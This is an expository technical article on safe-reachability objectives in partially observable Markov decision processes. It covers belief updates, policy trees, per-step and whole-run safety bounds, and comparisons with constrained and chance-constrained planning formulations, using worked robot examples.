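# Safe-reachability objectives in partially observable Markov decision processes

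## Planning with a hidden state: beliefs, policies and horizons

A safe-reachability objective applies to an agent, usually a robot, that cannot observe its state exactly. It requires the agent to reach a goal with high probability while keeping the probability of being in an unsafe state below a threshold on the way. The objective belongs to the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model a series of decisions by an agent that receives noisy observations of the state. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) then brought it into artificial intelligence. Roboticists now use it for navigation, autonomous driving, target search, grasping and work alongside people. *Partially Observable Markov Decision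 Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys these uses.

### The model

In a simple example, a robot moves between two cells, west and east, connected by a doorway. It has two actions. *Cross* drives it into the other cell, except that one time in ten the wheels slip and it stays where it was. *Look* leaves it in place. After either action, a sensor reports "west" or "east", and the report is correct 80% of the time.

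Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, define a POMDP by five components, and the two-cell robot has all of them:

- a finite set of states $S$ (west, east);
- a finite set of actions $A$ (cross, look);
- a finite set of observations $O$ (the readings "west" and "east");
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, so that $T(\text{west},\text{cross},\text{east})=0.9$;
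- observation probabilities $Z(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in $s'$, so that $Z(\text{east},\text{cross},\text{"east"})=0.8$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Most definitions add a reward, a number for each state and action, which the agent tries to accumulate. Wang and colleagues leave out the reward because their objective does not need it. With a perfect sensor, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows its state.

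The observation probabilities depend on the action as well as the state, so a designer can describe a robot whose sensor works well when the robot stands still and badly when it moves. There is no separate category of "sensing" actions. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action has some effect on both the world and what the agent knows. In an example from Lauri and colleagues, an autonomous car that slows down before a crossing loses a little time and learns what the pedestrians intend to do.

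### The belief and its update

A robot needs more than its latest reading to choose its next action, because if it reacts only to what it sees now, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Knowing the most probable state is not enough either. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is in an office building and almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It may do better to read the signs on the wall before acting on its best guess.

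The standard solution is to keep a *belief* $b$, the probability distribution over states given all actions and observations so far, where $b(s)$ is the probability it gives to state $s$. The robot can then discard the history, because the history contains no further information about the current state.

Each action and observation changes the belief in two steps, prediction and correction in the terms of *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models. Prediction takes place before the sensor reports. The probability of arriving in $s'$ is a sum over all the states the robot might have started from:

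$$\Pr(s'\mid b,a)=\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

Then the observation $o$ arrives. The probability of both arriving in $s'$ and observing $o$ is the predicted probability multiplied by $Z(s',a,o)$. Dividing by the total probability of observing $o$ gives the new belief, which is Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{Z(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)},$$

$$\Pr(o\mid b,a)=\sum_{s'}Z(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

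The denominator makes the new belief sum to one. It is also the probability of getting this particular observation, as assessed before the sensor reading.

Suppose the robot does not know which cell it is in, so its initial belief is 0.5 west and 0.5 east. Its sensor then reports "west". The robot has not moved, so the prediction is still 0.5 for each cell. Multiplying each prediction by the probability of a "west" reading in that cell gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for west and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for east. Dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.8 west and 0.2 east.

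The robot now tries to cross so that it ends up east. It will be east if it was west and the move worked, or if it was already east and the wheels slipped. The predicted probability of east is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for west. If the sensor then reports "east", the products are 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592 for east and 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for west. They sum to 0.644, so the belief in east becomes 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.919.

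If the sensor reports "west" instead, the products are 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148 for east and 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208 for west. They sum to 0.356, so the belief in east is 0.148 / 0.356, or about 0.416. The same action from the same belief can therefore leave the robot 92% confident that it has arrived or only about 42% confident, depending on the sensor report.

More evidence does not always remove uncertainty about the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with a row of four cells, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of the three other cells moves east twice and does not see the goal. Its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from one third to 0.45 and then to 0.736. But because moves can fail, its belief in each of the three cells stays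 above zero while the goal is out of sight. A task that required certainty about the robot's position would often be impossible here, however long the robot kept trying.

All these numbers assume that the model is correct. The belief gives the true probability of each state only if $T$ and $Z$ describe the real wheels and sensor. If the sensor is actually correct 65% of the time, the robot will still compute 0.919, which will be too high.

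### Policies as trees

A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. When the number of steps is limited, a policy can be drawn as a tree. The root is the first action, and each possible observation has a branch leading to the next action. For example, one policy for the two-cell robot is to look, then cross if the reading is "west" or look again if it is "east".

The tree branches only on observations, not on actions or hidden states. It doesn't branch on actions because a policy commits to one action at each point. *DESPOT* (2016), a paper on planning during execution, derives a policy tree from a belief tree that branches on every action and observation, by keeping one action at each belief and removing the rest. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) defines a policy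 so that it must treat two runs alike if they have produced the same actions and observations, whatever the hidden states were. The robot that is west and the robot that misread its sensor therefore both cross.

The *horizon* is the height of the tree, that is, the largest number of actions the policy may take. Some branches can end earlier. Lauri and colleagues write the horizon into the definition of the POMDP itself, as does the more recent *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026). Wang and colleagues instead treat it as a limit on the search for a policy. Their practical reason is that robots have limited energy and time and must often finish within a set number of steps anyway. (There is a theoretical reason too, since without such a limit the general problem is undecidable.)

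The right action can depend on the number of steps remaining as well as on the belief. An agent with many steps left may benefit from using one to gather information, but information gathered on the last step comes too late to use. A policy tree allows for this because nodes at different depths can hold different actions even when the belief is the same.

The drawback is the tree's size. With two possible readings, the number of routes through the tree doubles at every step, from four at horizon 2 to more than a million at horizon 20.

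One route from the root to the end of a branch, together with the beliefs along it, is an *execution path*: one possible sequence of beliefs, actions and observations. (Wang and colleagues use the word "plan" for this.)

### Beliefs as visible states

The robot cannot see which cell it is in, but it can always use the update formula to compute its belief from its initial belief, the actions it took and the sensor's readings. A POMDP therefore reduces to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, which are always fully observable, as Wang states in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2018 work.

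In this larger problem, only the next observation is random, and the new belief can be calculated once that observation is known, as *Towards Using Fully Observable Policies for POMDPs* (2022) explains. From a belief of 0.8 west and 0.2 east, crossing leads to a belief of 0.919 in east with probability 0.644, and to a belief of 0.416 in east with probability 0.356. These are ordinary transition probabilities between states that the robot can see.

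The larger problem is hard because it has so many states. Even with two cells, the belief in east can be any number from 0 to 1, and with a thousand cells the belief has a thousand components. Fixing the starting belief and bounding the horizon helps a good deal, because finite sets of actions and observations can then produce only finitely many beliefs. The two-step policy above can produce only six. Its tree has seven nodes, counting the ends of branches, but reading "east" and then "west" returns the robot's belief to 0.5.

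### Two sources of chance

In a POMDP, chance affects both which state results from an action, since a robot's wheels may slip, and which observation the agent receives, since the sensor may err. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) distinguishes the path, the sequence of states and actions that the agent never sees, from the history, the sequence of observations and actions that it does see. The two are not independent. A slip makes the sensor more likely to report a cell other than the intended one, so the reading helps the agent infer which state it is in.

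An execution path fixes the observations and leaves the states open. The two-step policy has four of them:

| Readings | Second action | Probability of these readings | Final belief in east |
|---|---|---|---|
| "west", then "east" | cross | 0.322 | 0.919 |
| "west", then "west" | cross | 0.178 | 0.416 |
| "east", then "east" | look | 0.340 | 0.941 |
| "east", then "west" | look | 0.160 | 0.500 |

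The third column gives the probability of each row's observations, and the fourth gives the probability that the robot ends up in the east cell given those observations. Multiplying the two in each row and adding up the results gives 0.77, the probability, before the robot acts, that it ends up in the east cell.

That figure is correct, and for many purposes it is enough. The usual way of valuing a policy produces the same kind of figure. Kaelbling and colleagues compute expected reward by averaging over the possible next states and, for each state, over the possible observations. But the average does not show that about a third of all runs (0.178 + 0.160 = 0.338) end with the robot assigning at most a 50% chance to having arrived.

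Suppose the robot must reach the east cell with probability above 0.7. If this means the probability computed at the start, the policy passes with 0.77. If it means the robot's belief at the end of each execution path, the policy fails on two of the four paths. The second requirement is stricter because it must hold whatever the robot observes, but it still allows some uncertainty about the state, so it does not guarantee that the robot arrives in every run. Even on the best path, with two readings of "east", the robot is still in the west cell about 6% of the time.

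### Requirements instead of rewards

Most work on POMDPs looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, but some tasks set a condition that a policy either meets or does not, such as fetching a cup without hitting a chair. Rewards can penalise unsafe states, but Wang and colleagues warn that the resulting policy may be too cautious or too risky depending on the numbers, and Wang adds that it is hard for users to find a reward that encodes the condition exactly. Chatterjee and colleagues had another reason to look beyond rewards, which are awkward for specifying that one event must come before another. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, can express this directly. Their 2014 paper lists "reach a goal while avoiding obstacles" among its objectives for robots and seeks policies that achieve such objectives with probability 1, which is difficult for a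 robot with unreliable wheels and sensors. In 2018, Wang and colleagues introduced the safe-reachability objective for robots, replacing the earlier demand for certainty with thresholds. To their knowledge, nobody had studied that version for POMDPs before. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), which deals with states the agent can see, combines the two approaches by maximising the probability of reaching the goal and treating only the limit on harmful states as a requirement.

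## What a safe-reachability objective requires

A phrase such as "reach the goal with probability above 0.9" doesn't specify what the agent knows when someone computes the probability, or which moments of the run count. Wang and colleagues specify both by defining the objective over beliefs instead of states. Their definition classifies beliefs, then execution paths, then policies.

### The definition

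The designer begins by marking some states as unsafe and some as goals. In the kitchen where Wang and colleagues test their method, a state is unsafe if the robot and an obstacle occupy the same cell of the floor, and it is a goal if the robot holds the target cup. The robot cannot see which kind of state it is in, so the requirement applies to the total probability that its belief gives to each kind:

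$$\mathit{Safe}=\Big\{b \;\Big|\; \sum_{s\ \text{unsafe}} b(s)<\delta_2\Big\},$$

$$\mathit{Dest}=\Big\{b\in\mathit{Safe} \;\Big|\; \sum_{s\ \text{goal}} b(s)>1-\delta_1\Big\}.$$

The designer chooses small values for the tolerances $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. With $\delta_2=0.2$, a *safe belief* assigns the unsafe states a total probability of less than 0.2. With $\delta_1=0.1$, a *goal belief* is a safe belief that assigns the goal states a total probability of more than 0.9.

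Both inequalities are strict, so a designer cannot require certainty by setting a tolerance to zero. With zero tolerance for unsafe states, *Safe* would be empty, because no belief gives those states a probability below zero. The designer can still require certainty by choosing the sets without the usual thresholds, because the general definition accepts any two sets of beliefs with *Dest* inside *Safe*.

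A goal belief must also be safe. The 2018 paper states this requirement in words but leaves it out of the formula for *Dest*. *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Newaz and colleagues, 2021) includes it in the formula, as above. The requirement is met automatically if no state is both a goal and unsafe and $\delta_1$ is no larger than $\delta_2$, since a belief with more than $1-\delta_1$ on the goal has less than $\delta_1$ left for everything else. Otherwise it has to be checked. For example, if $\delta_1=0.3$ and $\delta_2=0.2$, a belief with 0.75 on the goal and 0.22 on unsafe states passes the goal threshold of 0.7 but exceeds the safety limit of 0.2, so it is not a goal belief.

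An execution path $(b_0,a_1,o_1,b_1,a_2,o_2,b_2,\dots)$ satisfies the objective if, for some step $k$,

$$b_k\in\mathit{Dest}\quad\text{and}\quad b_i\in\mathit{Safe}\ \text{ for every } i<k.$$

The robot's belief must become a goal belief at some step $k$, and every belief before that must be safe. This includes the initial belief $b_0$, so a robot that starts with a 25% chance of already being in collision violates a collision threshold of 0.2 before it acts. The objective requires nothing after step $k$, so a robot that grasps the cup and then hits a chair has still met it. A designer who wants the trip back to be safe too must make the end of that trip the goal.

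If $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of execution paths that policy $\pi$ can generate and $\Omega_G$ is the set of paths that satisfy the objective, then $\pi$ is a *valid policy* when

$$\Omega_\pi\subseteq\Omega_G.$$

Every path has to succeed, but the step $k$ can differ between paths, so a robot with clear readings may finish in four actions while one with confusing readings needs nine. The robot can always tell when it has finished by computing its belief and comparing it with the thresholds, though it does not know whether it is actually in a goal state.

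### What "every path" ranges over

The paths in $\Omega_\pi$ differ only in their observations. Formally, each observation can be any member of $O$, but Bayes' rule does not define a new belief after an observation of probability zero. "Every path" therefore means every sequence of observations that has positive probability, however small, under the model.

For the two-cell robot, this can mean that no valid policy exists. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is in the east cell and must raise that belief above 0.7. Neither cell is unsafe. On the path where every reading is "west", looking lowers the belief in east. Crossing can raise it, but even a robot that was certain of being west would predict 0.9 for east after crossing, and a "west" reading would then reduce this to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.692. The belief in east therefore never exceeds 0.7 on this path, whatever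 the robot does. The path has positive probability at every horizon, so no policy is valid.

Yet a simple policy almost always works. The robot looks once, then crosses after every "west" reading and stops at the first "east", when its belief in east is at least 0.8. With a limit of ten actions, this policy fails in about one run in 6,500, and with a limit of twenty, in about two in a hundred million. These low failure rates do not help it meet the objective, because the definition does not weigh paths by how likely they are.

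The objective treats hidden states differently because an execution path does not determine them. If the robot may have hit a chair, its belief accounts for both outcomes, and the thresholds limit the probability of a collision. A robot following a valid policy can therefore still collide or end outside the goal.

The designer can limit how often a run misses the goal or is in an unsafe state by choosing the thresholds $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Every path ends in a belief that assigns the goal a probability above $1-\delta_1$, so the probability-weighted average over all paths is also above $1-\delta_1$. With $\delta_1=0.1$, more than 90% of runs end in a goal state. By the same averaging, at any one step before the goal belief is reached, the fraction of ongoing runs in an unsafe state is below $\delta_2$.

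These shares are correct only if the model is, because "every path" means every path the model allows, and the shares are computed with the model's probabilities. When Wang tested the approach on a physical robot in an office, he estimated the failure rate of its movements from 100 attempts and the error rates of the object-tracking cameras from 100 detections. Five failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to about 11% at the 95% confidence level, and a belief that is safe at a 5% failure rate may not be safe at 11%. If the robot receives an observation to which the model gives zero probability, the policy has no branch for it and the robot cannot update its belief.

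### Three meanings of "the probability of visiting unsafe states"

Wang and colleagues describe the objective as keeping the "probability of visiting unsafe states" below a threshold. That phrase can refer to at least three quantities. Write $U$ for the set of unsafe states and $s_i$ for the hidden state at step $i$:

- the probability of being unsafe now, given the observations so far, which is $\sum_{s\in U} b_i(s)$;
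- the probability of ever having been unsafe, which is $\Pr(s_i\in U \text{ for some } i)$;
- the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, which is $\sum_i \Pr(s_i\in U)$.

The definition of *Safe* limits the probability of being unsafe at the current step, whereas "visiting" suggests the probability of ever having been unsafe, which can be much larger.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor beside a wet strip of floor. At each of ten steps it drifts onto the strip with probability 0.1, regardless of what happened at the previous step, and its sensor provides no information. At the eleventh step it reaches the goal for certain. Wang notes that when only one observation is possible, as it is here, the policy tree has no branches. Each of the first ten beliefs along its single path assigns probability 0.1 to the unsafe state, which is below a threshold of 0.2, and the last belief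 is a goal belief, so the policy is valid.

The robot avoids the strip at all ten steps with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so it drives onto the wet floor at least once in about 65% of runs, even though its policy meets a safety threshold of 20%. With twenty steps, that share would be about 88%, and the policy would still be valid.

The gap between the quantities depends on how the danger at one step relates to the danger at the next. In each of the following cases the robot makes ten steps, learns nothing, and is unsafe at each step with probability 0.1:

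| How the danger arises | Unsafe at a given step | Ever unsafe | Expected unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.1 the robot starts on the wrong side of a line and stays there for all ten steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The robot drifts onto the strip independently at each step | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| A chair stands in one of the ten cells on the route, each equally likely, and hitting it does not stop the robot | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

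In the last case a collision is certain, because the robot drives through all ten cells and one of them contains the chair. But at each step the probability of a collision under its belief is at most 0.1, so the route satisfies the 0.2 threshold. In the kitchen test, the obstacles are also equally likely to be in any cell of one region, a collision means sharing a cell with an obstacle, and nothing in the description makes a collision end the run. The kitchen robot can look into neighbouring cells, so its beliefs change along the way and its actual risk may be very different. But the thresholds alone would not rule out such a route.

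In general, the probability of ever being unsafe is at least as large as the largest single-step probability and no larger than the sum of them all, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\max_i \Pr(s_i\in U)\;\le\;\Pr(s_i\in U\text{ for some } i)\;\le\;\sum_i\Pr(s_i\in U).$$

A designer who wants less than a 20% chance of any unsafe visit in ten steps can crudely ensure this by setting the threshold at 0.02 instead of 0.2. The ten single-step probabilities then add up to less than 0.2, which bounds the chance of any unsafe visit even if the visits are correlated. But the tighter threshold also rejects some good policies. It rules out the robot that may have started on the wrong side of the line, although that robot's chance of ever being unsafe is only 0.1.

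Wang and colleagues acknowledged the gap in 2021. After their definition, they note that the safety requirement limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, but that the probability of visiting one at some point during the plan may exceed the threshold. To bound that second probability, they refer readers to chance constraints, which limit the probability, computed from the start, that an execution ever enters an unsafe state. They leave combining these constraints with their own requirement to future work. The 2018 paper has no such note. Its main example, in which a robot chooses a hand to pick up a cup, would not have exposed the problem, because the robot starts in a safe state and acts only once. Whatever it then observes, the probability that it is in an unsafe state equals the probability that it has ever been in one.

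*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), which uses tools from control theory to check whether a POMDP is safe without solving it, also shifts from "reaching" to "being in". It describes safety as a limit on the probability of reaching a set of unsafe states, but its formal condition is $\sum_{q\in Q_u} b_t(q)\le\lambda$, where $Q_u$ is that set, $b_t$ is the belief at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is the limit. One version of the problem applies this condition at a single time and another at all times. Even the second version limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each time separately, not the probability of reaching one at some point in the run, so the robot in the corridor would pass with $\lambda=0.2$.

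Whether this is a fault depends on the harm. A limit at each moment is reasonable for a delivery robot that sometimes blocks a fire exit, because the harm depends on whether it is blocking the exit when a fire starts. If one collision can destroy the robot, the designer needs to limit the chance that it ever collides. Wang and colleagues recommend their objective particularly for autonomous driving and disaster rescue, where a violation may do irreversible damage, so the model has to keep a record of it.

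### Keeping a record of unsafe visits

The definition can stay as it is if the state includes the relevant history. The designer adds a *visit flag* $f$, which is 0 at the start and becomes 1 when the robot enters an unsafe state. It never returns to 0. (If the robot may start in an unsafe state, the flag is already 1 for that state.) Each state of the new model is a pair $(s,f)$, and the transition probabilities are

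$$T'\big((s,f),a,(s',f')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } f'=1 \text{ and } (f=1 \text{ or } s'\in U),\\ T(s,a,s') & \text{if } f'=0,\ f=0 \text{ and } s'\notin U,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot moves as before, and the flag only records where it has been. The sensor does not detect the flag, so the observation probabilities do not change. The designer then declares every state with $f=1$ unsafe, including those where the robot is back on dry floor.

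With the flag, the belief's total for unsafe states is the probability that the robot has been in an unsafe state at least once, given its observations. In the corridor, this total is 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, so the path fails the 0.2 threshold at the third step. The robot that may be on the wrong side of the line stays at 0.1 and passes. The robot on the route with the chair reaches 0.2 at the second step and fails, because the total must be strictly below 0.2. The flag classifies all three cases correctly, which the tighter threshold did not, and at most doubles the number of states.

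The designer still has to decide whether a state can count as a goal state after a collision. Suppose it can, so that a robot that hits a chair and then picks up the cup has reached the goal, and suppose both tolerances are 0.2. A goal belief then assigns a probability above 0.8 to holding the cup and below 0.2 to having ever hit anything, but the probability of holding the cup without having hit anything may be little more than 0.6. If only collision-free successes should count, the goal states must be limited to those with $f=0$, and the objective then requires a probability above 0.8 for holding the cup without having hit anything.

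No flag is needed if the robot can never leave an unsafe state, such as the bottom of a staircase. Being unsafe now and ever having been unsafe are then the same event, so the original definition already limits both. A designer could also make ordinary collisions permanent in the model, so that a robot that touches a chair stays in a "collided" state for the rest of the run. This adds less to the model than a flag does, but it changes what the model describes. A real robot that brushes a chair usually carries on and may still deliver the cup. Its later readings come from the cells it drives through, so a model that halts it will compute the wrong beliefs.

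### Safety over an interval and the goal at one time

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, build the whole-run requirement into the problem itself. Their robot moves in continuous time through a continuous space and receives measurements at separate moments. Given a goal set $S_g$, a set $S_a$ to avoid and an uncertain starting position, they look for control inputs such that

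$$\text{reach:}\quad \Pr[x_t\in S_g]\ge 1-\delta_g\ \text{ for some } t\ge 0,$$

$$\text{avoid:}\quad \Pr[x_t\notin S_a \text{ for all } t\in[0,T]]\ge 1-\delta_a,$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the mission. In the second line "for all $t$" is inside the probability. Moving it outside would give $\Pr[x_t\notin S_a]\ge 1-\delta_a$ for each $t$ separately, which is the kind of limit that the definition of *Safe* sets. Vahs and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because under a separate limit for each moment the chance that a whole run stays safe can fall towards zero as the run gets longer. (Their sentence has the chance of an *unsafe* run falling, an evident slip.) With $\delta_a=0.2$, the robot in the corridor would fail their condition, since it stays off the strip for the whole run with probability 0.35 and they would require 0.8.

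In a discrete-time model, a robot can clip the corner of a table while moving between two free cells without being in an unsafe state at any step. The condition of Vahs and colleagues applies in continuous time, so it also covers the movement between cells.

Their method also uses a record similar to the visit flag. A function $h_x$ is negative inside the avoid set and zero or positive outside it, and each sampled state in the robot's belief stores the lowest value of $h_x$ it has reached since the last measurement. If that value is negative, the sample has been in the avoid set since that measurement, even if it is outside now. Unlike the flag in the corridor, this record resets at each measurement, so covering a longer mission requires a further argument.

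One version of the objective requires a high probability of being in the goal region at a single time, which is the same for all runs. Suppose half of all runs cross the goal region at second 3, the other half cross it at second 6, and none stops there. Every run visits the goal, but the probability of being in it never exceeds one half. If the robot can stop on arrival, all the runs are in the goal region by second 6 and the problem disappears. Wang and colleagues let each path have its own finishing step, but they also count only the probability of being in a goal state at that step. Considering only the robot's current position makes the safety requirement weaker but the goal requirement stronger, because a robot is never more likely to be in the goal region now than to have visited it by now. The stronger goal requirement suits a task such as holding a cup, but for a task such as passing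 a checkpoint, the designer would want a second flag to record the visit.

The safety requirement also ends at different points in the two problems. In Wang and colleagues' definition, it ends at the goal belief. Vahs and colleagues tie it to the mission time $T$, so a robot that arrives early must remain safe until $T$. As the formulas stand, a robot that arrives late has no safety limit after $T$.

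The probabilities in the two 2026 formulas average over all the measurements the robot might receive, although the controller that Vahs and colleagues design responds to the current belief. A policy could therefore meet both conditions even if, after some sequence of measurements, the robot is probably in the avoid set. The 2018 definition rules out such a sequence before the robot reaches the goal belief. But it allows the corridor policy, which the 2026 problem rules out, so neither requirement implies the other.

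## A bound on every path compared with a bound on the average

Most methods for planning under risk limit the average risk. They use the same unsafe states and goal states as a safe-reachability objective, but they judge a policy by averages computed before the robot starts, so an alarming series of readings counts only in proportion to its probability. Wang and colleagues argue that their requirement better guarantees both safety and success. Their safety requirement is stricter than a limit on average risk for a one-step decision, but it can be weaker over longer runs unless the model records unsafe visits.

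### Four formulations that average

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty $P$ from the reward for every step in an unsafe state:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-P\cdot\mathbf{1}(s_t\in U)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, and $\mathbf{1}(s_t\in U)$ is 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Any ordinary POMDP solver can handle this, but the penalty $P$ is hard to choose. In *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, Undurti and How (2010) planned for a team of human and robot first responders in a city. They found that modelling constraints as large penalties did not produce good solutions even in a relatively simple problem.

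A small example shows one way the behaviour that Wang and colleagues warn of can arise. A delivery robot has three options. A shortcut has an expected reward of 10 and a collision probability of 0.5, a detour has 1.5 and 0.1, and staying at the depot has 0 and 0. The operator accepts a collision probability of up to 0.2, so the detour is the only acceptable trip. With a penalty $P$ per collision, the three options are worth $10-0.5P$, $1.5-0.1P$ and $0$. The shortcut is best when $P$ is below 20 and staying put is best above 20, so no penalty makes the robot take the detour.

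The second approach separates safety from reward. A *constrained POMDP* has a cost function $c$ beside the reward and puts an upper bound $d$ on the total expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a smaller value gives later steps less weight. If $c$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma=1$, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps. In 2008, Isom, Meyn and Braatz published an early offline method, which solves such problems before execution. Undurti and How's algorithm plans during execution and explicitly enforces the constraint. On their example problem, it produced policies comparable to those of an offline method.

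In the delivery example, the best policy under an expected-cost limit of 0.2 is to take the short cut with probability 0.4 and otherwise stay at the depot. The expected number of collisions is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which the limit allows, and the expected reward is 4, well above the detour's 1.5. The robot therefore sometimes takes the short cut, although the operator would never have approved it by itself. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proposes a variant with further limits that depend on the history, and shows that it always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas constrained POMDPs may not.

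A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an event instead of an expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi\big(s_i\in U\text{ for some }i\big)\le\Delta.$$

*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* defines both kinds of constraint. In the chance-constrained version, the agent cannot act after it enters a risky state, and the threshold $\Delta$ is called the agent's "risk budget".

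Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived a way to compute this probability, which they call the execution risk, and built a search algorithm on it. The idea behind such a calculation is that a robot is either unsafe already or it is safe now and may become unsafe later. Let $u(b)$ be the total probability that belief $b$ gives to unsafe states, and let $\tilde b$ be the same belief after removing those states and rescaling the rest to sum to one. The risk from $b$ onwards is then

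$$\rho(b)=u(b)+\big(1-u(b)\big)\sum_o\Pr(o\mid\tilde b,a)\,\rho(\tilde b^{\,o}),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes and $\tilde b^{\,o}$ is the belief after observation $o$. The sum over $o$ is where the averaging happens. An observation that leads to a high risk adds little to the total if it is rare.

Santana and colleagues' algorithm searches forward from the initial belief and discards branches when an optimistic estimate of their risk exceeds the limit. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that an action can pass this test and still violate the constraint. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) adds that if the search stops early, the current policy can be much riskier than the algorithm indicates.

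Sources also disagree about whether the finished search returns an optimal policy. Santana and colleagues describe its policies as optimal, and *Expectation Optimization* states that it converges to the best deterministic policy, but *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) states that it does not always return optimal solutions and gives no bound on the loss. Either way, a deterministic policy cannot choose at random, so the delivery robot would take the detour.

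The fourth formulation has no separate reward. It looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal state without entering an unsafe state first:

$$\max_\pi\ \Pr_\pi\big(\text{for some }k,\ s_k\text{ is a goal state and }s_i\notin U\text{ for all }i<k\big).$$

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, turn safe reachability into an ordinary reward problem. The robot receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal state, which ends the run, and no other rewards, so the expected reward is the probability of success. A run that enters an unsafe state first has failed for good, so the designer can end it there with no reward. Bouton and colleagues note that a requirement of this form needs no extra state variables. They then apply an existing approximate solver, which returns a policy and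 lower and upper bounds on the probability.

They wrongly describe the 2018 work of Wang and colleagues as an online method in which the agent maximises the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding dangerous states. The algorithm computes a policy before execution, and it searches for any policy that meets two thresholds on every path rather than maximising a probability.

### One cup, two hands

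Wang and colleagues compare the formulations using an example in which a robot takes a single action. The robot is in front of a storage area and can pick up a cup with its left or right hand. Either hand may hit the storage instead, which counts as an unsafe collision. A sensor then reports whether the hand holds a cup. The objective requires a probability above 0.8 of holding the cup and a probability below 0.2 of a collision, so $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.2$.

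| Hand | Outcome | Probability | Chance of a positive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | collision | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Left | holds the cup | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Right | collision | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Right | holds the cup | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Right | nothing happens | 0.05 | 0.8 |

With the left hand, the probability of a collision and a negative reading is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability of a successful grasp and a negative reading is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A negative reading therefore has probability 0.25, and after one the robot's belief is 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28 for a collision and 0.72 for a successful grasp, which violates both thresholds. After a positive reading, which has probability 0.75, the belief is 0.04 for a collision and 0.96 for a successful grasp.

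With the right hand, a positive reading is equally likely whatever happened, so the readings leave the belief at 0.10 for a collision, 0.85 for the cup and 0.05 for no change. This belief meets both thresholds.

| Formulation | Left hand | Right hand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $R$ for the cup, penalty $P$ for a collision | $0.9R-0.1P$ | $0.85R-0.1P$ | left |
| Highest reward with expected cost at most 0.2 | cost 0.10, reward $0.9R$ | cost 0.10, reward $0.85R$ | left |
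| Highest reward with collision probability at most 0.2 | risk 0.10, reward $0.9R$ | risk 0.10, reward $0.85R$ | left |
| Highest probability of reaching the goal safely | 0.90 | 0.85 | left |
| Safe-reachability objective | fails after a negative reading | passes after both readings | right |

The size of the penalty makes no difference here because both hands collide equally often, so the term $0.1P$ cancels. More steps would not help the left hand meet the objective either. The path with the negative reading reaches an unsafe belief before any goal belief, so it has already failed.

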